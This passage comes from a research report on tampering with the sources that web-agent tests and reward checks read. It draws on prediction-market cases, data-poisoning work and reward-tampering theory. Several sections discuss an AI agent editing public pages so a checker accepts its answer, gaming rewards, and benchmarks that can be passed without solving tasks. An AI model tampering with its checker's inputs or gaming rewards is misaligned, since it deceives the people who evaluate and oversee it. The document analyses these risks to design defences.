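Most changes that make answers outdated are accidental, but people also tamper with sources to alter the outcome of a check. The best-documented cases come from prediction markets, websites where people bet on real events, because a single web page or instrument can determine who gets paid.

### What people could alter, and why

In the task of finding the cheapest hotel in New York, a tamperer could aim at any of four targets:

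- The fact itself: a hotel really does sell one room at a huge loss next weekend.
- The source: the hotel posts a rate on TripAdvisor that it will never honour.
- The path between the source and the checker: someone changes the page after it leaves TripAdvisor, for instance in the browser that the checker reads.
- The stored record: someone edits the tester's stored answer or saved copy of the page, or a copy in a public web archive.

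A defence that works for one target may be useless for another. Calling the hotel would expose the false rate, but the hotel would confirm the loss-making rate because a guest could really book it.

Agents, developers, owners of sources and outsiders could all have a motive to tamper with a page. An agent whose training rewards high scores may learn any method that raises its score. A developer can advertise a good result, and often runs the test itself, so it knows which pages the checker will read and when. The owner of a source may want shopping agents to choose its hotel. An outsider normally has no reason to care how an agent does on a test, unless they have bet on the result.

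### The map of Myrnohrad

In mid-November 2025, Russian forces were approaching Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, and users of Polymarket, a large prediction market, were betting on whether the town would fall by 15 November. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that the bet depended on one intersection. Polymarket settled it using an online front-line map made by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. For several of its war bets, Polymarket also named a second map, but CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* describes this as a fallback in case the first was unavailable, so nobody had to compare the two.

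Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* gives the fullest account. Just before Polymarket settled the bet, someone at the institute edited the map to show Russian forces in control of the intersection, although there was no other evidence of such an advance. Polymarket paid out, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. Some winners stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, or $330 on a $1 stake, which implies that the chance of a Russian capture was priced at about 0.3% when they bet.

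The Institute for the Study of War responded on 17 November in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and dated it to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time. It said the edit was gone before the normal working day began on the 16th and played no part in its assessments. The institute apologized in the statement but didn't mention betting. It later told the news site 404 Media that it strongly objected to the use of its maps for settling bets and had not consented to it.

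On 18 November, the institute removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its daily maps and website. A source with knowledge of the incident told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. The institute did not answer the magazine's questions or confirm this.

Nobody has shown publicly who made the edit, why they made it, or whether they or an associate had bet. The timing makes tampering the most likely explanation, but the reports disagree about when the edit happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, which broke the story, says the map showed the town as captured just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That is 5:48 a.m. in Washington, most of a day before the night the institute names. The two accounts would agree if 10:48 were p.m. Washington time, but neither says it was.

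The size of the bet is also unclear. Responsible Statecraft says that users had put $1.3 million into the market, while The New Voice of Ukraine calls it trading volume. Trading volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so it doesn't show how much the winners took.

Polymarket also read the map before the institute considered it final. Staff edit the map throughout the day, and the institute's statement warns that any edit may be revised until the day's work is done. If Polymarket had waited until the next morning, it would have found no Russian advance. The institute now puts a note on the map while edits are under way and another when they are finished.

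Some Polymarket users suspect the same thing had happened before. On 29 October, shortly before Polymarket settled another bet, the institute's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. But front lines are hard to establish and mapmakers can honestly disagree, so this is weak evidence of tampering.

### A sensor, a journalist and a price

Polymarket also takes bets on the daily high temperature in Paris, and until April 2026 it settled them using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April. On the evening of 15 April, after the air had begun to cool, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Bets on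 the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount. One trader made over $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high.

Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. People on a weather forum suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, note that nobody had confirmed the cause. According to Euronews (2026), other data disagreed with the sensor on 6 April, but the bet reportedly depended on that sensor alone. Polymarket switched to another Paris airport on 19 April. (Euronews gives that as the date of the second spike, probably by mistake.)

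If someone did heat the sensor, they altered only the source for the question "How warm did Paris get?", since the city itself was no warmer. But if the question is "What was the highest temperature recorded at the airport?", they altered the fact itself, and 22°C is the correct answer. Narrowing the hotel task to "the cheapest hotel on TripAdvisor" has the same drawback, because anyone who can change the listing can change the correct answer.

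Bettors without access to a source can pressure the person who writes it. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside a suburb of Jerusalem. He explained in an interview carried by the radio station KWIT (2026) that a Polymarket bet counted a missile strike as a "yes" but falling fragments of an intercepted missile as a "no". People who had bet "no" wanted him to rewrite his report to describe fragments instead. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian describes death threats, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a message that gave him 90 minutes to change the story. Fox News quotes him as saying that people had wagered more than $14 million on that date, and that one bettor had offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

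The largest measured gains come from bets on the price of Bitcoin, where traders seem to have changed the price itself. Polymarket runs a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Until August 2026, it settled the contract on the price at a single instant, averaged across several exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies trading on Binance, the largest of these exchanges. After the contract launched in February, the net flow of buy or sell orders in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The price partly moved back soon after the period ended, which suggests that the late traders were pushing the price rather than reacting to news.

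Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of periods (about 1,600) in which this late push was largest relative to the rest of the period. A side with market odds of at least 90% ten seconds before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a large push went against it. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the periods with large pushes and roughly broke even in the others.

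The study inferred intent from profit. It labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of these periods and made at least $2,000 in them, so the chosen accounts were bound to look successful there. Better evidence comes from after 14 August, when Polymarket began settling on the average price over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result by only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, the accounts that met the same criteria made $7.4 million in the periods with large pushes. In 79 days under the new rule, they made $8,000. Some of the earlier profit could have been luck, but pushes also made little difference to the result under the new rule. A strong favourite lost 2.5% of the time when a push went against it, compared with 2.0% otherwise.

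### Earlier warnings from training data

Several years before these cases, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described how someone could exploit the delay between listing a web page and using it, or the schedule for copying it. The paper is about training data, but a benchmark that lists web addresses has the same structure.

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire in the meantime, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in some well-known datasets. To check whether somebody had already done this, they searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one, owned by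 a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Their other example was Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of itself on a fixed schedule. An editor may remove a false statement within minutes, but if someone added it just before a copy was made, it stays in that copy permanently. The team made no edits, but estimated from past records of how quickly editors undo bad changes that this could work for about 6.5% of articles in the English edition. The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts, so the real share is probably lower. The Myrnohrad edit was similar in that it lasted less than a day but the payout stood.

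Later work suggests that planted text often fails to reach its target. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) divides the process into three steps. The page must accept content from outsiders, the program that copies the page must keep that content, and the text must pass the filters that developers apply before training. An attacker has little or no direct control over any of these steps.

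Agents that search the web are a more immediate target because a page can affect them without a training run. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) finds that text planted on forums and similar sites can mislead them if it stays up long enough for search engines to list it. After a draft of the paper became public, some Reddit communities noticed similar attempts and had to change how they moderate posts. The planted text makes the agent's answer wrong but doesn't necessarily change the ground truth. If the checker reads the same page, however, it accepts the wrong answer.

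### Are tests of web agents exposed?

None of the betting cases involved a test of a web agent. The argument that such tests are vulnerable to tampering assumes that the score depends on the source, an interested party can change the source, that party can predict when the checker will read it, and nobody compares the reading with an independent record. All four assumptions seem to have held for the Myrnohrad bet, but they hold less well for most agent tests.

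One false reading determines the outcome of a bet, whereas a benchmark's score depends on many sources, often stored answers rather than live pages. Few of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data, and passing one more of its 369 tasks raises the success rate by only 0.27 percentage points. A developer would have to alter many pages to improve the score noticeably. Tampering is a greater risk when many tasks share a website, as in WebVoyager, or when a benchmark takes its questions from Polymarket, where a false settlement would become the stored answer.

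The second premise requires someone to have both motive and access, and often nobody does. An outsider who has bet on a benchmark result can't rewrite TripAdvisor's listings, and TripAdvisor, which can, has little to gain from an agent's score. Fabian's experience shows that people without access may try to get it through threats or bribes, though a bet on an AI benchmark would have to be large to justify that.

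The agent itself is the most worrying potential source of tampering, because training can give it a reason to tamper and a browser can let it edit wikis, forums and other pages that accept edits. But none of the cases above shows an AI agent altering a public page to make its own answer correct. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. That shows only that agents can write to public sources. An agent may also have easier ways to get a high score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that near-perfect scores were possible on nine of them without solving a single task. Still, the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because to find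 one a tester would have to review everything the agent wrote to the web, as well as its answers.

Unlike a bet, which has a public deadline, a test can run on a private schedule, so a brief edit is useless to most outsiders. A developer who runs the test can still time an edit, and so can the agent itself, since a checker like OSWorld's reads the page just after the agent finishes. Timing hardly matters on a page that nobody watches, because a false edit may stay up for months.

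The fourth premise is more plausible for agent tests than for bets, where people quickly noticed the Myrnohrad edit and the Paris readings. Some had lost money. Others followed the data for their own reasons, including Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance that pays out under set weather conditions. A test of an agent has no losing bettors to complain when a wrong answer passes, so a tester who wants an independent comparison has to arrange one, for example by checking a second source.

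The first two premises are essential to the argument, while the other two only make tampering easier to carry out and harder to detect. The argument is therefore strongest for checks that read a live page that the agent or its developer can edit. For a typical task on a big commercial site, an ordinary redesign is much more likely than tampering to spoil the check.

### Reading at an unpredictable time

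A tester can make brief tampering much less useful by hiding when the checker will read the page. Suppose someone can keep a false version up for one hour before anybody corrects it. If they know when the checker will read the page, they can make sure the false version is up at that time. If the checker reads at a random moment in a 30-day period (720 hours), there is only a 1 in 720 chance that it will read the false version.

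The chance *p* that a reading at a random time is false is the time the false page stays up divided by the length of the period. A tamperer can raise this chance by leaving the page up longer or repeating the edit, but this gives other people more time to notice. The tester can lower it further by taking three readings at independent random times and accepting whatever at least two of them show. The chance that at least two of the three are false is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

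| Time the false page stays up | One reading at a known time | One random reading in 30 days | At least two of three random readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 0.14% | 0.0006% |
| 1 day | 100% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 1 week | 100% | 23% | 14% |
| 20 days | 100% | 67% | 74% |

The extra readings help only if the page is false for less than half the period. If it is false for more than half, they make the check worse, because most of them show the false version.

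Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar defence, in which Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism, so roughly 90% of articles would be safe from a single false edit made at a random moment. The protection is weaker on quiet pages, where bad edits last longer, and against people who use several accounts to restore a removed edit.

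Checking a page at a random time gives less protection when the real answer changes quickly. A checker can wait 30 days to read the year a museum opened, but it has to read a hotel price sooner, because after 30 days it would be comparing the agent's answer with a different price. If the checker reads the page at a random time within two hours of the agent's visit, a false page that lasts one hour affects half of the readings.

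For sources with active editors, it may be better to copy the page at a fixed time and wait before using it. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding a Wikipedia copy for a while and applying any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The copy still shows the page as of the chosen date, which copying at a random time can't guarantee.

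Averaging suits numbers that change constantly, as the Bitcoin contract shows. Dai and colleagues also mention a random closing time as a possible remedy, but have no data on it. A daily high depends on a single moment and stays in the record afterwards, so neither a random reading time nor a delay would have helped with the Paris bets unless Météo-France had corrected its record. A 5°C spike that lasts 12 minutes can set the day's high but adds only 1°C to the hour's average. However, settling the bets on that average would change what people were betting on.

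These figures for random timing assume that the tamperer can't learn or choose the time. A developer who runs its own test could pick a convenient moment or repeat the test until a reading came out well, so somebody else has to draw the time and only the first result should count. The owner of a website learns the time from the checker's request. If the owner can also recognise the checker, the server can send it a false page while sending everybody else the real one.

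## Training on rewards read from the live web

People can correct a wrong test score once they find the stale answer behind it, but correcting an answer after training doesn't undo what the agent learned from it. Training also usually repeats its questions, so each wrong answer counts many times. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had a model attempt each question 16 times on each of three passes through the data, so one wrong answer affected the grading of 48 attempts.

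### Eight attempts at one question

Many search agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same question with one another. It computes an advantage for every attempt:

*advantage = (reward for this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

A positive advantage makes the steps of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

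*Search-R1* (2025), a widely used method for training search agents, relies on existing sets of questions with stored answers. One question asks how many times the University of Georgia has won the championship of the SEC, a US college sports league. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the stored answer is 13, but the correct number is now 16.

Suppose an agent with live web access makes eight attempts at this question. In six it reads a current page and answers 16. In the other two it answers 13, which it remembers from its original training data. The checker's stored answer is still 13, so the two old answers get a reward of 1 and the six current ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each old answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each current one gets −0.58. If the stored answer had been 16, the advantages would have been −1.73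 and +0.58. The stale answer therefore reverses the sign of every advantage without reducing its size, which trains the agent to rely on its memory instead of the page.

If *k* of *n* attempts match the stored answer, each matching attempt gets an advantage of √((*n* − *k*)/*k*), and each of the others gets −√(*k*/(*n* − *k*)).

| Attempts out of eight that give the old value | Advantage of each old answer | Advantage of each current answer |
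|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If none of the eight attempts at a question gives the old value, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from the question. But an agent that gives the old value only 5% of the time will do so at least once in 34% of groups of eight attempts. Training then makes the old value more common until all eight attempts give it. The rewards are then equal again, so the question stops having any effect, and the training log shows that the agent always answers it correctly.

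How far this habit spreads depends on the other questions. When a fact hasn't changed, memory and page agree, so the reward can't favour one over the other. When the model never knew the answer, only searching helps, which teaches it to read. Whether a changed fact teaches the agent to read depends on which of three things is out of date:

| Page the agent reads | Stored answer | Model's memory | What the reward favours |
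|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Old | Old | Memory |
| Current | Current | Old | The page |
| Old | Old | Current | The page |
| Missing | Correct | Correct | Memory |

Old pages with old answers can therefore be better for training than live pages with old answers. The agent learns some outdated facts, but it also learns to report what it reads.

### Why the rewards alone cannot reveal the error

An agent can't discover a stale answer from its rewards, however long it trains. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of this. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 that reflects what the designers want. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function *C* may have altered:

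*observed reward in state s = C<sub>s</sub>(true reward in state s)*

Where the check works, *C* leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so *C* turns any true reward there into 1. For the championship question, *C* changes the reward for answering 16 from 1 to 0 and the reward for answering 13 from 0 to 1.

Failure can be measured by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst strategy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward is reversed (0.9 becomes 0.1) and the corruption reverses it back. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two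 worlds always add up to the same total, so any gain in one is matched by an equal loss in the other.

In the reverse case of the championship question, an agent earns a reward for answering 13 and none for 16. It would get the same rewards whether Georgia had won three more titles and the stored answer was stale, or somebody had vandalised the page and 13 was still right.

Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't help an agent much. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where only two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state. Even an agent that knows all this and tries to work out the true rewards can do almost as badly as possible, losing 99% of the achievable reward if any of 100 states could be corrupt. This is a worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how agents usually perform.

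The solution, which the paper calls decoupled feedback, is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. The agent can learn the true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe. It can also take a majority vote if at most *q* states give false readings and it has more than 2*q* readings. For example, three readings are enough if at most one can be false.

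For a web check, this suggests reading the number of championships from three sources. However, the guarantee depends on the limit *q*, and websites often copy one another. If all three sites took the number from the same outdated article, all three readings are wrong, and so is the result of the vote.

### When the agent changes the page itself

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study errors that an agent causes by interfering with its own reward. They distinguish between changing the reward function, which turns information into a reward, and changing the information that goes into it, which is input tampering. In one of their examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

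An agent that edits a web page before the checker reads it is also tampering with the input. The checker's code works as intended, but on a false page. If the agent instead overwrites a stored answer inside the checker, it is more natural to say it has changed the reward function. A website redesign or a false rate posted by a hotel is neither kind of reward tampering, because the agent didn't cause it, but it still corrupts the reward in the sense of the 2017 paper.

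Whether an edit counts as tampering can depend on the task's wording. Suppose an agent posts a false room rate on TripAdvisor. If its task was to find the cheapest hotel in New York, it has tampered with the input. If its task was to find the cheapest hotel on TripAdvisor, the input is accurate, because TripAdvisor does list that rate. The edit then looks more like what the paper calls gaming, where an agent exploits a badly designed reward without falsifying the checker's input.

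The incentive to tamper also depends on whether the agent and the checker share the same view of the information. An agent that falsifies a shared view loses information it needs for the task, but this doesn't happen when the two look separately. Web checkers often read a page after the agent has finished and no longer needs it, which makes the incentive about as strong as it can be. An agent will act on that incentive only if it can edit the page and tries doing so at least once during training.

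Everitt and colleagues propose a different remedy for each kind of tampering. Designers can make an agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function later. This would protect the stored answer but not the page. To protect the page, designers can base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions, for example by withholding it whenever the log shows that the agent edited the source. The paper proves that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some fixed strategy reliably does the task. But the proof uses a reward that is given only for following that strategy, and a designer who knew the strategy could program it directly.

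### Random errors, systematic errors and errors the agent can cause

Random errors mostly slow training down. If a checker reverses each verdict with probability *e*, correct attempts earn 1 − *e* on average and wrong ones earn *e*. Correct attempts still earn more as long as *e* is below one half, and the difference becomes clearer with more attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes a method that estimates the error rates and corrects for them. In a small simulation, the method kept working when those rates changed during training.

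Pages that fail to load at random cause errors of this kind, although they only turn successes into failures. Small models may still cope badly with these false failures. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which trains a four-billion-parameter model using live web tools, warns that training can collapse when they are frequent. Its developers check for timeouts, server error codes and unusual delays, then discard the failed attempts that these explain or treat their rewards as neutral. As described, this filter wouldn't catch a page that loads normally but shows a new value.

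A stale answer causes the same grading error every time, so the errors don't average out, and the agent fits them more closely with more training. Zhu and Kang trained a model on maths problems whose stored answers were all wrong, and its accuracy on separate tests was 8–10% lower than after training on correct answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower. When half were wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, some designed to correct noisy rewards, did about as badly as the basic method.

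This experiment resembles the championship question because the wrong answers came from the same model before training. They were mistakes it already tended to make, like answering with an old value from memory. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, even though its maths got worse. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

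When Zhu and Kang replaced every stored answer with a random one, the model ended up worse than before training, although the formula for groups suggests that a wrong stored answer does no harm if the agent never gives it. Occasional lucky matches with the random answers may be enough to do damage when there is nothing correct to learn. Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people, in a task that turns questions into database queries. They had to correct 372 of 600 stored answers, and models trained on the uncorrected set were 5–12% less accurate.

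Errors that the agent can cause may become more common during training, because each rewarded error makes the agent more likely to cause it again. GRPO also gives a success the largest advantage when successes are rare. If one attempt in eight finds a way to falsify the page and the other seven honestly fail, the falsified attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. On a hard task, honest attempts hardly ever succeed, so training reinforces little besides the falsification. In the 2017 paper's example of an exploitable reward, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

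A common safeguard penalises the agent for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that this limits how much a bad reward can change the agent but doesn't fix a reward that is stale or exploitable. It also cites a method that handles changing human preferences by giving older data exponentially less weight. A trainer could weight stored answers the same way, though an answer's age is weak evidence of whether that particular fact has changed.

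### Live, fixed and simulated search

Many agents train on the live web, but their rewards rarely come from it. In the papers that specify the reward, the ground truth is nearly always a stored answer. These systems differ mainly in which pages the agent searches.

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) let their agent search the open web. They argue that fixed collections may lack necessary information and don't prepare an agent for messy pages. The reward is −1 for an answer in the wrong format and otherwise depends on how many words the answer shares with the stored one. The stored answers come from four older question sets, so they may no longer match the current pages the agent reads.

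The team used a language model to remove time-sensitive questions, such as who the current CEO of Apple is. It also removed every question that the model could answer at least once in ten tries without searching. The purpose was to keep the agent from relying on memory, but the filter probably catches many stale answers as well, because it compares the model's replies with the stored answer. If a model gives the old value a quarter of the time, there is a 94% chance that it will do so at least once in ten tries and the question will go. (Search results could still be out of date, since the team reused them for a period such as seven days.)

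*Search-R1* uses a fixed collection, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and rewards exact matches with the stored answer. The copy can't change, but it is incomplete. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 9,000 training questions from three common datasets and found that the copy lacked the evidence for 3,321.

An agent should fail these questions every time and learn nothing from them. But the agent trained with Search-R1's method got 1,697 of them right at least once. It got 831 right on every attempt, so it learned nothing from those either. The other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong attempts. The right answers to these were probably guesses from memory, which training rewarded.

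Zhao and colleagues then added the missing pages and retrained. Agents trained on the incomplete copy scored 2 to 6 points lower, a larger gap than the one between training methods. The gap almost vanished when the team removed the unanswerable questions from both versions. This is good evidence that missing pages harm training, but rewarding guesses may not be the main reason. The Search-R1 agent scored about 46 after training on the answerable questions alone, against 49.5 in the paper's main comparison, which seems to use the completed copy. Much of the loss may therefore come from having fewer useful questions.

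A fixed collection can also be much larger. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stored about 32 million real web pages. A language model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, and the team deleted each source article from the collection so that the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. An article may contradict the remaining pages, but the mismatch doesn't grow during training because the collection doesn't change.

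Their difficulty filter would be risky with stale answers, however. The team has the agent attempt each question eight times and keeps only questions with between one and seven correct attempts. The championship question would pass with two attempts marked correct. If all eight attempts had given the current value, the filter would have removed it. The filter therefore keeps a stale question only when some attempts, but not all, match the outdated answer, and training on such questions can teach the agent to give outdated answers.

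*ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a language model that writes both useful and misleading documents, which get harder to use as training goes on. The paper reports better results than training with a real search engine, though running the simulator requires costly processors. Because a model makes up the documents, they can be wrong, though they can't go out of date.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing the facts as well. They built a fictional world of about 3,600 documents and generated over 41,000 questions from it, for about $50. They kept a link between two documents only if at least five of 15 test searches found the target document. The stored answers match the pages by design, and the agent can't answer from memory because the people and cities don't exist. However, the agent gets no practice with the changing or conflicting sources it will meet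 on the real web.

Cost is a major reason for avoiding live search. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass through 30,000 questions takes about 720,000 searches and costs more than $500. Qu and colleagues made 73.2 million searches and page requests during training, and estimate that commercial services would have charged $59,000 to $243,000 for them. Some developers combine simulated and real environments. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), WebSailor-V2 uses a simulator for quick experiments and a managed real environment for the final training.

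The most controlled comparison found little difference in accuracy. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two agents with identical settings, one with live Google results and the other with a local Wikipedia collection. The live version was 1.88% more accurate on average over five tests, while local training was 13 times faster. Other comparisons point in both directions:

| Test | Trained with live search | Trained on local pages |
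|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle: DeepResearcher against R1-Searcher | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| GAIA: two versions of ASearcher | 38.8% | 26.2% |
| xbench-DeepSearch: two versions of ASearcher | 32.0% | 43.0% |
| GAIA, text only: AgentCPM-Explore against LiteResearcher | 63.9% | 71.3% |

The Bamboogle figures come from Zheng and colleagues, the ASearcher figures from Zhang and colleagues, and the last row from Qu and colleagues. The first and last rows compare agents from different teams, with different training questions and methods, so they are weak evidence about live search itself. The ASearcher results are more informative, but live training helped on one test and hurt on the other. None of these comparisons separates the effect of wrong rewards from that of slow searches, failed requests or more varied pages.

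### Has anyone measured rewards spoiled by changed pages?

None of these studies counts the rewards that were wrong because a page had changed, or measures how those rewards affected an agent. The nearest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had a language model audit Search-R1's training questions. The model flagged 20.64% as defective, including 12.75% as time-sensitive. One example is a question about India's rank among the world's economies, for which the stored answer is seventh and the paper gives fourth as correct.

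The 12.75% is a share of questions, not of rewards. Some flagged answers may still be correct, and Search-R1's agent reads Wikipedia as it was in 2018, when many of the old answers were true. An agent that found 13 championships there would get a reward for reading carefully. Zhang and colleagues fairly object that an undated question leaves the agent guessing which year's figure to report, but the fault then lies with the question rather than with a changed page.

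They also blame these defects for the collapse of Search-R1's training after about 160 steps, while their own agent improved steadily. But their agent trained on different questions and documents, and its tasks gradually became harder. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Zhao and colleagues list studies that attribute similar collapses to other causes, such as successful and failed attempts sharing so many steps that training suppresses good steps.

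Suppose someone reused Search-R1's questions with live search and no filter, and every time-sensitive answer was stale. If the agent gave the old answer on 5% of its attempts at the time-sensitive questions, a rough estimate is that about 4% of all groups of eight attempts would train it towards an old answer. At 25% of attempts, the share would be about 11%, similar to the share of questions that rewarded probable guesses in the incomplete Wikipedia copy.

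Researchers could measure the effect directly by training two copies of an agent on the same questions with live search, using the original stored answers for one and freshly checked answers for the other. They would also need to save the pages each agent saw, since a page could change again before they compared the runs.

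## Testing agents on a frozen copy of the web

If the pages an agent reads never change, a stored answer that matches them today will still match them next year. Every agent also gets the same test, whenever it runs. The tester controls what the agent can find, which matters because an agent on the open web sometimes finds the answers to its own test. But a frozen copy can lack pages that the agent needs, and it can include information from after the date it is supposed to represent.

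### Four ways to hold the web still

The simplest method is to collect many pages once and let agents search only those. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service over two such collections. One has about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a 2022 crawl of frequently visited sites, and the other has over 180 million pages from late 2024. The same search always returns the same pages in the same order. Agents and checkers can also request the stored text of any page by its original address, so a checker can test a citation against the text the agent read, even if the live page is gone.

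Ning and colleagues ran five research agents on 1,000 questions, once with each agent's usual commercial search service and once with stored pages from ClueWeb22. They measured what share of the key points each report covered, taking the points from pages that people had clicked after typing the same question into Bing. The best agent covered 65% of the points with the stored pages and 61% with commercial search, and the order of the agents barely changed. The comparison favours the stored pages, though, because the clicked pages come from ClueWeb22. BrowseComp-Plus uses a much smaller collection of about 100,000 documents, chosen to include the evidence for each of its questions.

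A fixed collection suits tasks that only require reading. For tasks that change something, such as placing an order, the tester can host whole websites, as WebArena does. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists 31 self-hosted websites for the new version of the OSWorld benchmark and none for the original. XLANG Lab had to repair the original when live sites changed. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests an agent on the new version, a dated release includes the task definitions, files, virtual machine and mock websites.

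Hosting the sites matters more for OSWorld 2.0 because its 108 tasks are long. An agent needs more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 before. Epoch AI reports that each task has about 27 checkpoints and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. If changes to live sites gave each checkpoint an independent 1% chance of breaking, about 24% of the tasks would be impossible (1 − 0.99²⁷).

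A release of this kind still doesn't hold everything constant. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to ask a person for information or permission, and a language model plays that person. *LongHorizon-Harness* uses Qwen3.7-plus for this role, for the checker and for the agent. Two teams could therefore run the same release, use different models for the checker and get different verdicts.

Instead of storing whole sites, testers can also store the replies to an agent's requests. StableToolBench, which Guo and colleagues built after finding that most of ToolBench's calls failed, first checks for a stored reply. If there is none and the real service doesn't work, a language model makes up a plausible reply. This keeps old tasks usable, but an invented reply can be wrong or contradict a stored one.

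An archive with a cutoff date gives the agent only pages captured before a chosen day. Researchers use such archives mainly to test forecasting, where the agent must not see what happened after that day.

| Method | What it keeps fixed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | Page text, and usually search results | Needed pages are missing, or the answers are in the collection |
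| Self-hosted sites | Pages, and how they respond to the agent's actions | The sites differ from real ones |
| Stored or simulated replies | Replies to requests seen before | Invented replies to new requests are wrong |
| Archive with a cutoff date | The latest date of anything the agent reads | Pages have the wrong date, or later events affect the search ranking |

### When an agent finds the test online

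Benchmark questions and their answers are often on the same web that agents search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this affected six sets of medical questions, 6,803 in all. They distinguish three types of leakage:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the benchmark, or to a site that often hosts exam questions. The agent has not opened the page yet.
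- Question-context leakage: a page that the agent opens contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the page contains both the question and its answer.

A program detected metadata leakage by searching web addresses for telltale words, such as "quiz" or a dataset's name. It detected question-context leakage by finding the longest run of text that a page shared with the question. A language model judged whether the page also contained the answer. On 160 questions that people also labelled, the model found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

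Most of the results come from one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, because it shows every search it makes and every page it opens. The table combines the study's figures for every question whose answer was leaked.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
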